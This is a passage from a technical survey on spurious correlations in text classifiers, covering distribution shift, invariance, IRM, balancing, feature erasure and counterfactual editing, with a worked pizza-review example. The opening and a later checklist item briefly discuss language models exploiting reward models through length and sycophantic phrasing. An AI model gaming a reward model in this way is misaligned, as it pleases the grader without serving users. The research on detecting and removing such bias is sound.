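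Several later methods measure or remove the dependence differently. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) records only whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, which avoids predicting exact lengths. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) replaces MMD with another measure of dependence. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) leaves training unchanged and adjusts selected neurons when the model is in use. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits a trained model to reduce its dependence on attributes such as length and confidence, selecting which attributes to target for each new dataset.

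*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes penalties like Wang and colleagues' because developers must name the unwanted attribute in advance, and it is hard to foresee everything a language model might exploit. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by asking a language model which qualities should matter, such as factual accuracy, and editing answers to change those qualities. This method doesn't require a list of the qualities that shouldn't matter.

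Yang and colleagues instead divide the model's internal representation into two parts and calculate the reward from only one. The other part is meant to hold irrelevant attributes, so training changes the representation until a second network can't predict people's choices from that part. This may not put length in the right part, because if people chose longer answers, length predicts their choices, and training would tend to remove it from the irrelevant part. A proof that the method recovers the right division assumes data from several environments in which the irrelevant attributes vary.

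The experimental results are better than this argument suggests. When the researchers replaced the correct final answer to a math problem with a wrong one, the reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model. They also report that the rewards depended less on length and sycophantic phrases.

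## Judging whether the correlation will fail in use

A classifier that relies on a feature it should ignore can stay accurate for years if the feature keeps accompanying the same label. It can lose accuracy when the texts it classifies in use differ from its training texts, a difference called a distribution shift. Whether a shift lowers accuracy depends on the classifier, and we can calculate the loss by hand for the pizza reviews.

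### Two shifts in the pizza reviews

In the 1,000 reviews, α is 0.6, β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.8, so reviewers prefer pizza to sushi and seldom use negation. The classifier that searches for "pizza" is right whenever the food and the sentiment agree, so its accuracy is (1 + α)/2. The classifier that searches for "delicious" is right whenever the review contains no negation, so its accuracy is (β₊ + β₋)/2.

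Suppose tastes reverse, so that α becomes −0.6. Or suppose tastes stay the same but reviewers start using negation in half their reviews, so that both betas become 1/2.

| Classifier | Original reviews | Tastes reverse | Negation in half of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for "pizza" | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Searches for "delicious" | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Combines verb and adjective | 100% | 100% | 100% |

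Each side of the dispute over single-word correlations is right about one of these shifts. The first ruins the classifier that uses "pizza", the kind of word that worries Eisenstein most. The second makes the classifier that uses "delicious" no better than guessing, which supports Gardner and colleagues' distrust of every single-word correlation. If reviewers negated 90% of their praise and 80% of their complaints, that classifier's accuracy would fall to 15%.

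On a test set drawn from the original reviews, one of the two single-word classifiers would score five points higher than the other, but neither failure would show up.

### How much accuracy a shift costs

Let γ be the share of texts in which the feature and the label agree, as when a pizza review is favourable or a sushi review is not. If the classifier's accuracy is a₁ on these texts and a₀ on the texts where they conflict, its overall accuracy is γa₁ + (1 − γ)a₀. When a shift changes γ to γ′ and leaves a₁ and a₀ as they were, accuracy changes by

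(γ′ − γ) · (a₁ − a₀).

The first factor is the change in the association, and the second is a rough measure of reliance. If either is zero, the shift doesn't affect accuracy. For the classifier that searches for "pizza", the change in accuracy is (0.2 − 0.8) · (1 − 0), a drop of 60 percentage points. The classifier that searches for "delicious" is right 85% of the time whether or not food and sentiment agree, so its accuracy stays the same.

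The loss also depends on how many texts contain the feature. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) inserted the name Morgan Freeman mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones, then trained a simple classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small language model. The classifier labelled 87.0% of reviews correctly when the name agreed with the sentiment and 57.4% when it conflicted. If the correlation reversed completely, accuracy would fall by about 30 points among reviews that name one of the actors. If only one review in twenty does so, overall accuracy would fall by 1.5 points, which a developer might not notice, even though the classifier would be nearly useless on those reviews.

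Researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by each combination of label and feature value. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy if only the group sizes change.

This protection covers only the groups we choose to form. If we group the pizza reviews by food and sentiment, the classifier that searches for "delicious" has a worst-group accuracy of 80%, but its accuracy drops to 50% when negation becomes more frequent. Negation changes the wording within each group, so the accuracy for each group falls. Grouping by negation and sentiment would have revealed the weakness, because the classifier gets every negated review wrong.

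### Do frequencies change more readily than meanings?

Eisenstein supports his claim that word frequencies change more readily than word meanings with the principle of sparse mechanism shift, which holds that a complex causal system consists of many independent parts and that moving to a new setting changes only a few of them. He also draws on the linguist Douglas Biber, who studied differences between kinds of text and argued that frequencies vary while categorical facts about a language are generally stable.

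The claim is a sensible first guess, but the principle doesn't identify which few parts will change, and there are exceptions in both directions.

A word's effect on the label can change with the subject. "Unpredictable" is praise for the plot of a thriller but a complaint about a car's steering. The standard for the label can change too. If one forum tolerates insults that another forbids, the same comment has a different true label on each, even though its words mean the same thing.

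Some frequencies are stable. Negation still predicted the contradiction label when Proebsting and Poliak replaced SNLI's crowdworkers with language models, perhaps because the instructions stayed the same. It is therefore better to ask what produced a correlation, and whether that cause will change, than to rely on a general rule about frequencies.

### A guarantee for invariant classifiers

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* gives a guarantee for invariant classifiers under shift. It applies to new data with the same causal graph and the same share of each label as the training data. Only the non-causal association between the label and the attribute Z may differ, because the common cause or the rule for selecting texts has changed. For example, book reviews may be rare in training but common in use, or the training data may include only films with at least 100 reviews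 while the classifier has to handle all films.

Under these conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest expected error on the training data is also the invariant classifier with the lowest expected error on the new data. A developer can therefore find it without seeing a single text from the new setting. The result holds in three cases:

- The label causes the text.
- The text causes the label, there is selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
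- The text causes the label, there is confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the common cause simply adds to the effect of the text on the label.

The proof is short when the label causes the text. An invariant classifier uses only W, the part of the text that Z does not affect, so the best it can do depends on

P(Y | W) = P(W | Y) · P(Y) / P(W).

A change in the common cause or the selection rule does not change P(W | Y), because W depends on them only through the label. P(Y) is the same by assumption, and these two distributions determine P(W). The best prediction for each W and its error rate are therefore the same in both settings.

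The conditions exclude many ordinary changes. If book buyers value detailed reviews and shoe buyers value short ones, the common cause, product type, changes the effect of detail on helpfulness instead of adding a separate effect. The relation between detail and helpfulness then depends on the mix of products, and no classifier can learn the new relation from the old data. The share of each label often changes as well, which can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to spurious correlations. A classifier that recognises 95% of harmless comments and 60% of toxic ones is right 91.5% of the time when one comment in ten is toxic, but 77.5% of the time when half are.

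The guarantee also covers only comparisons between invariant classifiers. A classifier that is not invariant may do better in every setting the theorem allows. Veitch and colleagues prove this with an artificial text that records only whether the label and the attribute are both 1. Suppose, for example, that reviewers write "another triumph from the master" exactly when a film is good and its director is famous. The director's fame affects whether the phrase appears, so a classifier that is invariant to fame must ignore the phrase. Yet every review with the phrase is favourable, whatever the correlation between fame and quality.

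Suppose half of the reviews are favourable and the phrase is the only evidence. If 70% of the good films have a famous director, a classifier that searches for the phrase classifies 85% of the reviews correctly. If 30% do, it classifies 65% correctly. An invariant classifier has to give every review the same label, so it is right half the time in both settings.

Invariance to an attribute is the best worst-case policy when the association is purely spurious and every value of the attribute occurs with at least two labels. Any advantage a classifier gains from the attribute then becomes a disadvantage if the association reverses. But a developer with good reason to think that pizza will stay popular would lose accuracy by choosing invariance to guard against an unlikely reversal.

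### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on the Amazon reviews described earlier, with sentiment as the attribute and either helpfulness or clothing category as the label. They trained BERT on reviews whose label and sentiment agreed 30% of the time, then measured its accuracy on test sets with other levels of agreement. All the sets had equal numbers of each label.

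The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell steeply as the agreement rose. At 80% agreement, the classifier that predicted helpfulness did worse than chance. Adding the penalty that matched the causal direction made accuracy much steadier, though somewhat lower on data like the training data, because the classifier no longer used the association.

The category version of the experiment is more realistic than the helpfulness version. In the category data, the researchers only changed which reviews they included, and a real change in selection could have the same effect. In the helpfulness data, the association depends on how many votes a review needs to count as helpful, so each test set used a slightly different definition of the label. A shift on a shopping site would not normally arise that way.

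In the MultiNLI experiment, the label and the presence of a negation word define six groups. The penalty conditioned on the label greatly improved accuracy on the worst group and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the plain penalty brought no improvement. When the penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label, so it was wrong about every pair with a different label and its worst-group accuracy was zero.

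### Invariant risk minimization

These penalties require a developer to name the attribute in advance. Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead requires training data from several sources, or environments, in which the unwanted correlation has different strengths. The practical version minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ( dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ],

where Φ is the classifier's score for a text and Rₑ is its average error in environment e. Multiplying the scores by w makes the classifier more or less confident. The penalty is zero if a small change in confidence would not reduce the error in any environment. A classifier that relies on "pizza" can't achieve this when 90% of the pizza reviews on one website are favourable and 70% on another, because the same confidence can't suit both.

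In 2021, Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tried the method on NLI in increasingly realistic settings. Each row gives the results on test examples where the feature always pointed to the wrong label:

| Setting | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial language of single letters | 0% | 100% |
| SNLI with artificial markers in the hypothesis | 79.2% | 83.5% |
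| SNLI, misleading hypotheses | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| MultiNLI, misleading word overlap (F1 score) | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The method works perfectly in the artificial language but hardly at all on real text. In the last row, the standard deviation between training runs was 2.0 points for ordinary training and 3.9 for the new method, so the difference between their scores may be due to chance. On HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, the new method did worse than ordinary training. With less training data, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

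Some of this fits the theory of the time. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proved that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes classifiers that come very close to satisfying the objective but still rely on the unstable features for most test inputs.

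Grunenwald and colleagues report much better results. They tested three datasets with three sources of correlation each, and completely reversed the correlation in the test data. The method raised accuracy on the reversed data by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lowered it by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. However, they trained only a single layer on top of a fixed language model. They also built the two environments so that the strength of the correlation differed, and few developers have environments like that.

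Their figures for ordinary training are more useful for judging a threat. In one experiment, the classifier had to tell two professions apart from short biographies. Gender matched the typical gender of the profession in 80% of one training set and 99% of the other, and the test data reversed this pattern. Average accuracy was 28.3% for the five pairs of professions most similar in meaning, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for the five least similar, such as rapper and nurse. The researchers suggest that a classifier relies more on gender when the other evidence is weak. They had also deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the biographies, which weakened that evidence further, so cleaner data might produce smaller drops in accuracy.

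### How far language models fail

Most text classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate P(label | text) directly. A generative classifier learns how likely each text is under each label and picks the label that maximises P(text | label) · P(label). *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that generative classifiers should be less vulnerable to shortcuts because they have to model the whole text, whereas a discriminative classifier can stop learning once a shortcut fits most of the training data.

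Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Both teams tested their classifiers on CivilComments, the dataset of online comments, where mentions of religion, race, sex or sexual orientation correlate with toxicity:

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, discriminative | 90.6% | 53.3% |
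| Li and colleagues, generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues, BERT (discriminative) | 93.0% | 44.8% |
| Kasa and colleagues, GPT-2 (generative) | 88.3% | 32.8% |

Li and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while the rows from Kasa and colleagues show pretrained models. The classifiers may also use different thresholds for calling a comment toxic. The smallest generative model in the study by Kasa and colleagues had an overall accuracy of 88.6%, a weighted F1 score of 0.833 and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Kasa and colleagues count this as a failure on the hardest demographic group, but a classifier that ignored the text and called every comment harmless would get exactly the same scores if 11.4% of the comments were toxic.

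If a similar share of the comments in the other study are toxic, Li and colleagues' generative classifier was less accurate than that trivial program. It must have labeled many harmless comments toxic, and a classifier that does this tends to be more accurate on the groups of toxic comments. Its better worst-group accuracy may therefore come from labeling more comments toxic as well as from relying less on shortcuts.

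In a second experiment, Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite short film reviews as Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the training data, up to 90% of the positive reviews were in slang and up to 90% of the negative ones were Shakespearean. At the 90% level, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and near zero for the generative GPT-2. They reported overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. If one of four equal groups scores zero, overall accuracy can't exceed 75%, so the 90% probably comes from reviews that kept the training correlation. If so, testing on ordinary data would not have revealed GPT-2's almost total failure on one group.

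Neither type of classifier is reliably safer. On CivilComments, the smallest gap in the table between overall and worst-group accuracy is 18 points, and the classifier with that gap has the lowest overall accuracy.

A developer who prompts a large language model instead of training it on labelled examples avoids teaching it the accidental correlations in one dataset. The model can still pick up correlations from its original training data, which the developer usually can't inspect, or from examples in the prompt.

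*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) tested toxicity detection with models including GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model, o4-mini and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which social group a comment was about. The models tended to be less accurate on the same groups, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 between pairs of models, so replacing one model with another may not help. The differences between groups don't prove that the models rely on group names, because comments about some groups may be harder to judge for other reasons. Accuracy was 20% higher on comments written by GPT-3 than on comments written by people. Because GPT-3 wrote 40% of the test data, the overall score overstates how accurate the models would be on a forum where people write the comments.

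Further training can reintroduce a correlation. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained three Llama models to follow instructions, using data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples were spurious. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, average accuracy on one task was 40.1% with 10% spurious examples and 37.1% with 90%. The largest model lost 4.2 points and the smallest lost 1.6, so greater size did not reduce the loss here. The losses are small, and the evidence about classifiers is only indirect because following instructions is a different task from classification.

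None of these tests includes the strongest models of 2026. Those models may make fewer such errors, but a developer can't know whether they do on a particular task without testing them.

### Questions to ask about a planned deployment

An analyst can answer most of these questions before anyone has labelled a text from the new setting:

1. What produced the correlation, and will it still be there? A classifier that reads notes only from the hospitals in its training data may be safe to use their writing styles, so long as the mix of patients at each stays similar.
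2. How many texts will contain the feature, and how accurate is the classifier when the feature conflicts with the label? Together with a guess at the new association, these figures give the expected loss.
3. Will the words that modify the feature become more common? A classifier that searches for "delicious" is at risk wherever people write more negation or sarcasm.
4. Will the labels have the same shares and the same definition? If not, accuracy can change even for a classifier that uses no shortcuts.
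5. Can anyone gain by adding the feature? Senders of spam will copy whatever words get their messages through a filter. Similarly, a language model trained to please a reward model will learn to produce the phrases it favours. In both cases, using the classifier causes the shift.

Once the classifier is in use, simple monitoring can miss a shift. When tastes reverse in the pizza reviews, half of the reviews still mention pizza and 55% still contain "delicious". The classifier that searches for "pizza" still labels half of them positive, and its confidence is unlikely to drop. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a related problem in language models, where spurious correlations undermine methods that use a model's confidence or consistency to detect false statements.

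Combinations of words are more informative. The number of reviews that contain both "pizza" and "delicious" falls from 380 in 1,000 to 170, which an analyst can see without labels. To confirm the cause, someone has to label new reviews. With 100 labelled pizza reviews, the standard error of the favourable share is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 80% to 20%. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take several hundred reviews.

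## Choosing a remedy that fits the kind of feature

When a correlation proves dangerous, a developer can change the training texts or how the classifier learns from them. The right change depends on whether the feature is irrelevant to the true label, like "pizza", or necessary for determining it, like "wasn't", because a remedy that works well for an irrelevant feature can ruin the classifier if applied to a necessary one.

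### Balancing the pizza reviews

Balancing a feature means making it occur equally often with each label. The 1,000 reviews contain 400 favourable and 100 unfavourable reviews of pizza, and 100 favourable and 400 unfavourable reviews of sushi. If we keep 100 random reviews from each group, the food no longer predicts the sentiment. The classifier that searches for "pizza" is right about only half of the remaining 400 reviews, so training no longer favours it. The classifier that combines verb and adjective is still right about all of them.

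Cutting the large groups to the size of the small ones discards 600 reviews. Reweighting keeps every review but counts each one from a large group as 0.625 and each one from a small group as 2.5, which gives every group a total weight of 250. However, a mislabelled review from a small group then counts four times as much as one from a large group.

Balancing "delicious" serves a different purpose, because the sentiment depends on that word. The smallest group is the 50 favourable reviews that say "wasn't disappointing", so we would keep 50 reviews with each of the four wordings. "Delicious" alone then no longer predicts the sentiment, and negated wordings make up half of the training texts instead of 15%. The classifier should therefore be more likely to learn how the verb and the adjective combine.

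But food still correlates with the label. Of the pizza reviews in this set of 200, 80% are favourable, so "pizza" is now the best single-word predictor. Balancing food and adjective together would leave 80 of the original 1,000 reviews, ten in each of eight groups.

### Why balancing everything fails

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can remove every shortcut and still leave a dataset worth learning from. Their example reviews containing "very good" and "not bad" showed that balancing single words leaves shortcuts among combinations, and that balancing every combination also removes everything a classifier should learn. Combinations carry meaning, so if "was delicious" had to occur equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews, a classifier could not learn that the phrase is praise.

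They illustrate this loss with the XOR task, in which the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. To balance the pairs, they add a copy of each example with the opposite label and an extra symbol in front. Each pair of inputs then appears equally often with both labels, so the original rule no longer works. In this small case, a classifier could still get all eight examples right by also reading the extra symbol, so the balancing has only moved the signal from combinations of two to combinations of three.

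Developers of large datasets often balance by filtering, which means training a model and discarding the examples it classifies easily. Gardner and colleagues examined the SNLI examples that a related method selects as "ambiguous" because a model's confidence in the correct label fluctuates during training. These examples contained far fewer significant words than a random sample of the same size, even among words with only a slight skew. But filtering can remove a word almost entirely. Nearly every example with "nobody" is a contradiction, so if we discard the examples that this word makes easy, the classifier has little chance to learn what it means.

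Schwartz and Stanovsky note that models soon score well on filtered datasets. The first baseline on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, scored 47%, and a later model scored 93%. On WinoGrande, another such test, scores rose from 79% to 90%. Schwartz and Stanovsky attribute these gains to larger models finding subtler correlations, but scores would also rise if the larger models understood the sentences better.

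They also doubt that full balance would be desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows this can interpret a sentence that doesn't mention anyone's mood. A dataset in which gifts brought joy only half the time would hide that fact. They think a model should often be able to fall back on such knowledge when the text gives no further information, even though it will sometimes mislead because some gifts are unwelcome. They make an exception for stereotypes about social groups, where they see good reason to stop a model from learning the correlation at all.

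As an alternative, they suggest adding training texts with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that a model learns how context changes a word's meaning. They also suggest letting a classifier decline to answer. In their example, a RoBERTa model labelled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. They acknowledge that one sentence doesn't show how common the problem is. Finally, they suggest giving a large pretrained model a few examples instead of training it on a large labelled dataset. They didn't test any of these remedies.

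The argument is convincing against trying to remove every correlation, but much weaker against balancing one feature that a developer has shown to be irrelevant. Its proponents accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and help a model on new data.

### Balancing punctuation and word overlap

Joshi and colleagues tested whether balancing makes a classifier equally accurate with and without a feature. Their irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks added to the end of some MultiNLI hypotheses, and their necessary feature was word overlap. In the high-overlap group, more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise, and in the low-overlap group, less than 20% did. They sampled each group so that the three labels were equally common, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on both.

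Accuracy differed little between the groups for the exclamation marks but a lot for word overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data.

The likely reason is that the two groups require different knowledge. A reader needs to know that "whole" and "entire" mean the same to see that "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week", but needs to know about Canada to see that someone who lives in the north of the country lives in a cold place. Equal label shares don't provide this knowledge, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that a necessary feature may also require more examples of the rare combinations, or a larger model.

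This test is harsher than ordinary balancing, in which the classifier trains on both groups. The comparison is also uneven, because adding exclamation marks changes nothing else in a pair, while high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differ in many ways. Balancing may therefore still help with overlap, but the result shows that a gap in accuracy can remain after balancing even when the classifier doesn't treat overlap as evidence of entailment. Equal accuracy is therefore a poor check for a necessary feature, though it is a reasonable one for an irrelevant feature.

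### Erasing the feature from the classifier

Another approach is to remove the feature from the classifier's internal representation (the list of numbers it computes for each text) instead of changing the texts. In the pizza reviews, a classifier that can't detect the food can still label every review correctly. If it can't detect the verb, its accuracy is at most 85%. If it can't detect the adjective, it does best by guessing from the food, which gives 80%. Removing a necessary feature may therefore make a classifier rely on an irrelevant one.

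Joshi and colleagues tried this with iterative null-space projection. The method trains a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to detect the feature from the representation. It then removes the direction the probe used and trains another probe on what is left. After about 300 rounds, the probes could no longer detect much of the word overlap, but accuracy on NLI had dropped sharply for high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, the pairs the method should have helped most. Erasing the exclamation-mark feature had no significant effect on accuracy.

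Three hundred rounds remove up to 300 of the representation's 1,024 dimensions, so some of the damage may come from losing other information. But LEACE, a more selective method, gave similar results when Ravuru and Srivastava used it to erase the patterns that UNMASK had found. BERT's accuracy fell by about 15 points on MultiNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI. RoBERTa lost only 2 points on SNLI, perhaps because the researchers had verified fewer patterns to erase. On film reviews, erasing sentiment words lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. But on CivilComments, where most of the patterns were mentions of social groups, erasure raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%.

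An edit test of a classifier's predictions is a better check on whether some other remedy has worked than a probe, which can mislead because a classifier can represent a feature without using it. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a probe could extract each feature after four kinds of debiasing. Word overlap was at least as easy to extract as before after all four. This doesn't mean the debiasing failed, because a classifier may need to represent a feature, as it must represent "not" to understand "not good". The exclamation marks became much harder to extract after balancing by subsampling, which lowered the score from 47.6 to 10.2, but one of the other methods left the score slightly higher than before. Even after subsampling, a probe could detect the marks with 97.7% accuracy.

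### How often an edit should change the label

A developer can also weaken a correlation by editing existing texts and adding the edited versions to the training data. Gardner and colleagues worked out when a set of edited texts will be free of single-word correlations. They assume that there are two labels and that a person picks a text at random, changes some of its words and labels the new version.

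The result is easiest to understand from a short calculation. Take the edited texts that contain a certain word, and let p be the share whose original label was 1. Let s be the probability that the edit changes the label, and assume that it is the same for both original labels. The share that have the label 1 after editing is then

P(new label = 1 | word) = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

After editing, the share of favourable texts among those that contain a given word equals 1/2 only if the original share, p, was 1/2 or the share of edits that change the sentiment, s, is 1/2. Suppose 80% of the texts that mention pizza are favourable and the edits leave "pizza" in place. If no edit changes the sentiment, the share stays at 80%. If half of the edits change it, the share becomes 50%, and if all of them do, it becomes 20%, which reverses the correlation.

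We get p = 1/2 if the original data is unbiased, in which case there is nothing to repair, or if the editor always switches the word, adding it where it is missing and deleting it where it occurs. Switching works because every edited text with the word then comes from an original without it, and those originals are balanced in the model of biased collection. But doing this for the whole vocabulary is impractical, since it would mean adding every missing word to every text. The practical advice is therefore to change the label about half the time.

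The proof assumes that the words in a text, the editor's decisions to change them and their effects on the label are independent of one another. Gardner and colleagues say that no human editing of real language can meet these conditions, and that edits that violate them can bias previously unbiased data. They treat the result as a guideline. An editor should change the label about half the time, avoid any link between the words changed and the new label, and keep running the z-test on the results.

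They compared the guideline with two existing sets of human-edited texts. One came from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For the median word in these questions, 43% of the edits had changed the answer, and hardly any words still had a significant correlation. At this rate, a share of 80% would fall to about 54%. In the other set, which came from the IMDB film reviews, every edit had changed the sentiment (s = 1.00), and the edited reviews had about as many single-word correlations as the originals.

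The contrast is consistent with the result, but other differences could also contribute. An editor turning a negative review into a positive one will often add a word like "great", which keeps the usual correlation between "great" and praise, but the independence assumption rules this out.

### Training on edited pairs

Flipping every label is less of a problem if the developer trains on the original and edited texts together. If each pizza review has a twin that still mentions pizza but has the opposite sentiment, exactly half of the pizza reviews are favourable. What happens to the other words depends on what the editor changed:

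| Training data | Favourable share with "pizza" | Favourable share with "delicious" | Accuracy of searching for "delicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 original reviews | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Plus 1,000 edits that swap the adjective | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Plus 1,000 edits, half swapping the adjective and half the verb | 50% | 67% | 67.5% |

Both kinds of editing make "pizza" uninformative. Only the second kind makes "delicious" much less useful for predicting the label, because it adds many reviews in which "delicious" follows "wasn't". If editors always make the easiest change that turns praise into complaint, the classifier learns little about negation.

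The first large-scale attempts at edited pairs used human editors, notably in Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). Later results were less encouraging, as in Huang, Liu and Bowman's *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020). According to Ravuru and Srivastava, Joshi and He (2022) showed that the benefit depends on the kind of edit, as the pizza reviews would lead us to expect. Joshi and colleagues suggest collecting edits that control for one chosen feature, instead of letting editors change whatever they like.

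Language models have since made edits cheaper. Ravuru and Srivastava describe a method by Jaimes (2025) that finds suspicious pairs of adjacent words and has a language model edit the premise so that the label changes. Jaimes tested it on SNLI with a small model, ELECTRA-Small. Editing the premise suits a correlation between the hypothesis and the label because the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't tell the original example from the edited one.

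Ravuru and Srivastava chose not to train on their edited texts because they worried that the edits would introduce new correlations, and because they wanted to keep the texts for testing. A developer who does train on edited texts should test on edits from a different source, since the classifier may have learned to recognise the first editor's habits.

### Reweighting without group labels

Balancing and reweighting normally require someone to record which training texts have the feature. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) describes a method that instead infers the groups of training texts from the classifier's mistakes.

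One method first fine-tunes BERT with a penalty that makes the numbers in its final representation uncorrelated with one another, with the aim of having each represent a separate feature. It then freezes everything except the last layer, which turns these numbers into a prediction. For each label, it splits the training texts into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and gives more weight to the smaller group. Finally, it retrains the last layer with an extra term that favors numbers with a high probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) for the prediction. It estimates PNS by setting one number at a time to zero and measuring how the prediction changes.

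The need for such weighting is clear from their MultiNLI training set. It has 206,175 pairs, but only 1,521 of them are entailments with a negation word. Keeping 1,521 pairs for every combination of label and negation would discard more than 95% of the data. Zhou and Zhu report these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Feature | Ordinary training | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Mentions of social groups | 57.4% | 70.7% |
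| MultiNLI | Negation | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Yelp reviews, rewritten | Style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| Beer reviews | Comments on aroma or appearance | 90.0% | 93.0% |

Overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CivilComments and 1.7 on MultiNLI. A method that is given the true groups and minimises error on the worst one still did better on MultiNLI, with 77.7%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the figures for ordinary training on the first two datasets come from another team's paper.

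They call the features their method selects "causal," but the method measures the classifier's reliance on each number, not a feature's effect on the true label. (The paper's bound on PNS subtracts the probability of a different label without the number, whereas the standard bound subtracts the probability of the same label. This is probably a misprint, since it would reward numbers that make no difference.) On the Yelp reviews, the PNS term alone raised worst-group accuracy by less than a percentage point. Adding the term to the other two parts raised worst-group accuracy from 87.0% to 88.7%, but more training runs are needed to confirm that gain.

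Mistakes are also an imperfect substitute for groups because a classifier can get a text wrong when the text contradicts a shortcut, is hard to understand, or has the wrong label. It makes sense to read a sample of the mistakes before giving them more weight, since doing this to mislabeled texts makes a classifier worse.

### The best remedy differs between tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several remedies on NLI and toxic comment detection. They formed the groups from UNMASK's patterns, so nobody had to label them by hand.

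One remedy, product of experts, trains the main classifier alongside a small model whose input is only the suspect features, and multiplies their probabilities during training. Afterwards, the main classifier is used alone. For a pizza review, the small model would predict a positive label with a probability of 0.8. If the main classifier starts by giving both labels equal probability, the combined prediction has an error of 0.2 on each favourable pizza review and 0.8 on each unfavourable one. The 400 favourable reviews and the 100 unfavourable ones therefore push the main classifier in opposite directions with the same total force, 80 each, so it doesn't learn to associate pizza with praise. The same would happen with "delicious", but the main classifier could still learn how "delicious" combines with "wasn't", because the small model's input doesn't include the combination.

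Deep feature reweighting is simpler. It freezes the trained classifier except for the last layer, then retrains that layer on balanced groups. The table shows the results for BERT, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | HANS accuracy | CivilComments worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0% | 64.7% |
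| Retraining the last layer | No gain | 71.8% |

Product of experts with group weights did best on HANS, with a gain of 12.6 points, though the gain varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gain was smaller for RoBERTa, at 4.1 points, because RoBERTa started from 74.5%. On CivilComments, product of experts trailed retraining the last layer, which did best. But retraining the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points without making the model more robust.

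Ravuru and Srivastava explain the reversal by noting that the last layer can only reweight signals that the rest of the classifier already computes. If a comment's mention of a religion and its hostile tone are separate signals, the last layer can ignore the mention and keep the tone. To do well on HANS, a classifier has to work out who did what to whom, and if the frozen layers don't compute this, retraining the last layer can't supply it. This explanation fits the distinction between irrelevant and necessary features, but a comparison of two tasks can't establish it, especially since the tasks also differ in their labels and in how the researchers measured success.

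On CivilComments, retraining the last layer lowered overall accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Worst-group accuracy was 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that an earlier study reached with hand-labelled groups. UNMASK had no access to the group labels, but its patterns covered six of the dataset's eight social groups. When the researchers instead used the ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%. Those ten words were all insults, and none named a social group.

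With product of experts, the result was reversed, and worst-group accuracy was lower with UNMASK's patterns (66.0%) than with the list of insults (69.3%). The classifier that used UNMASK's patterns was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight social groups but less accurate on toxic ones, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more abuse. Both classifiers were debiased, so this comparison doesn't show how either differs from one trained in the ordinary way.

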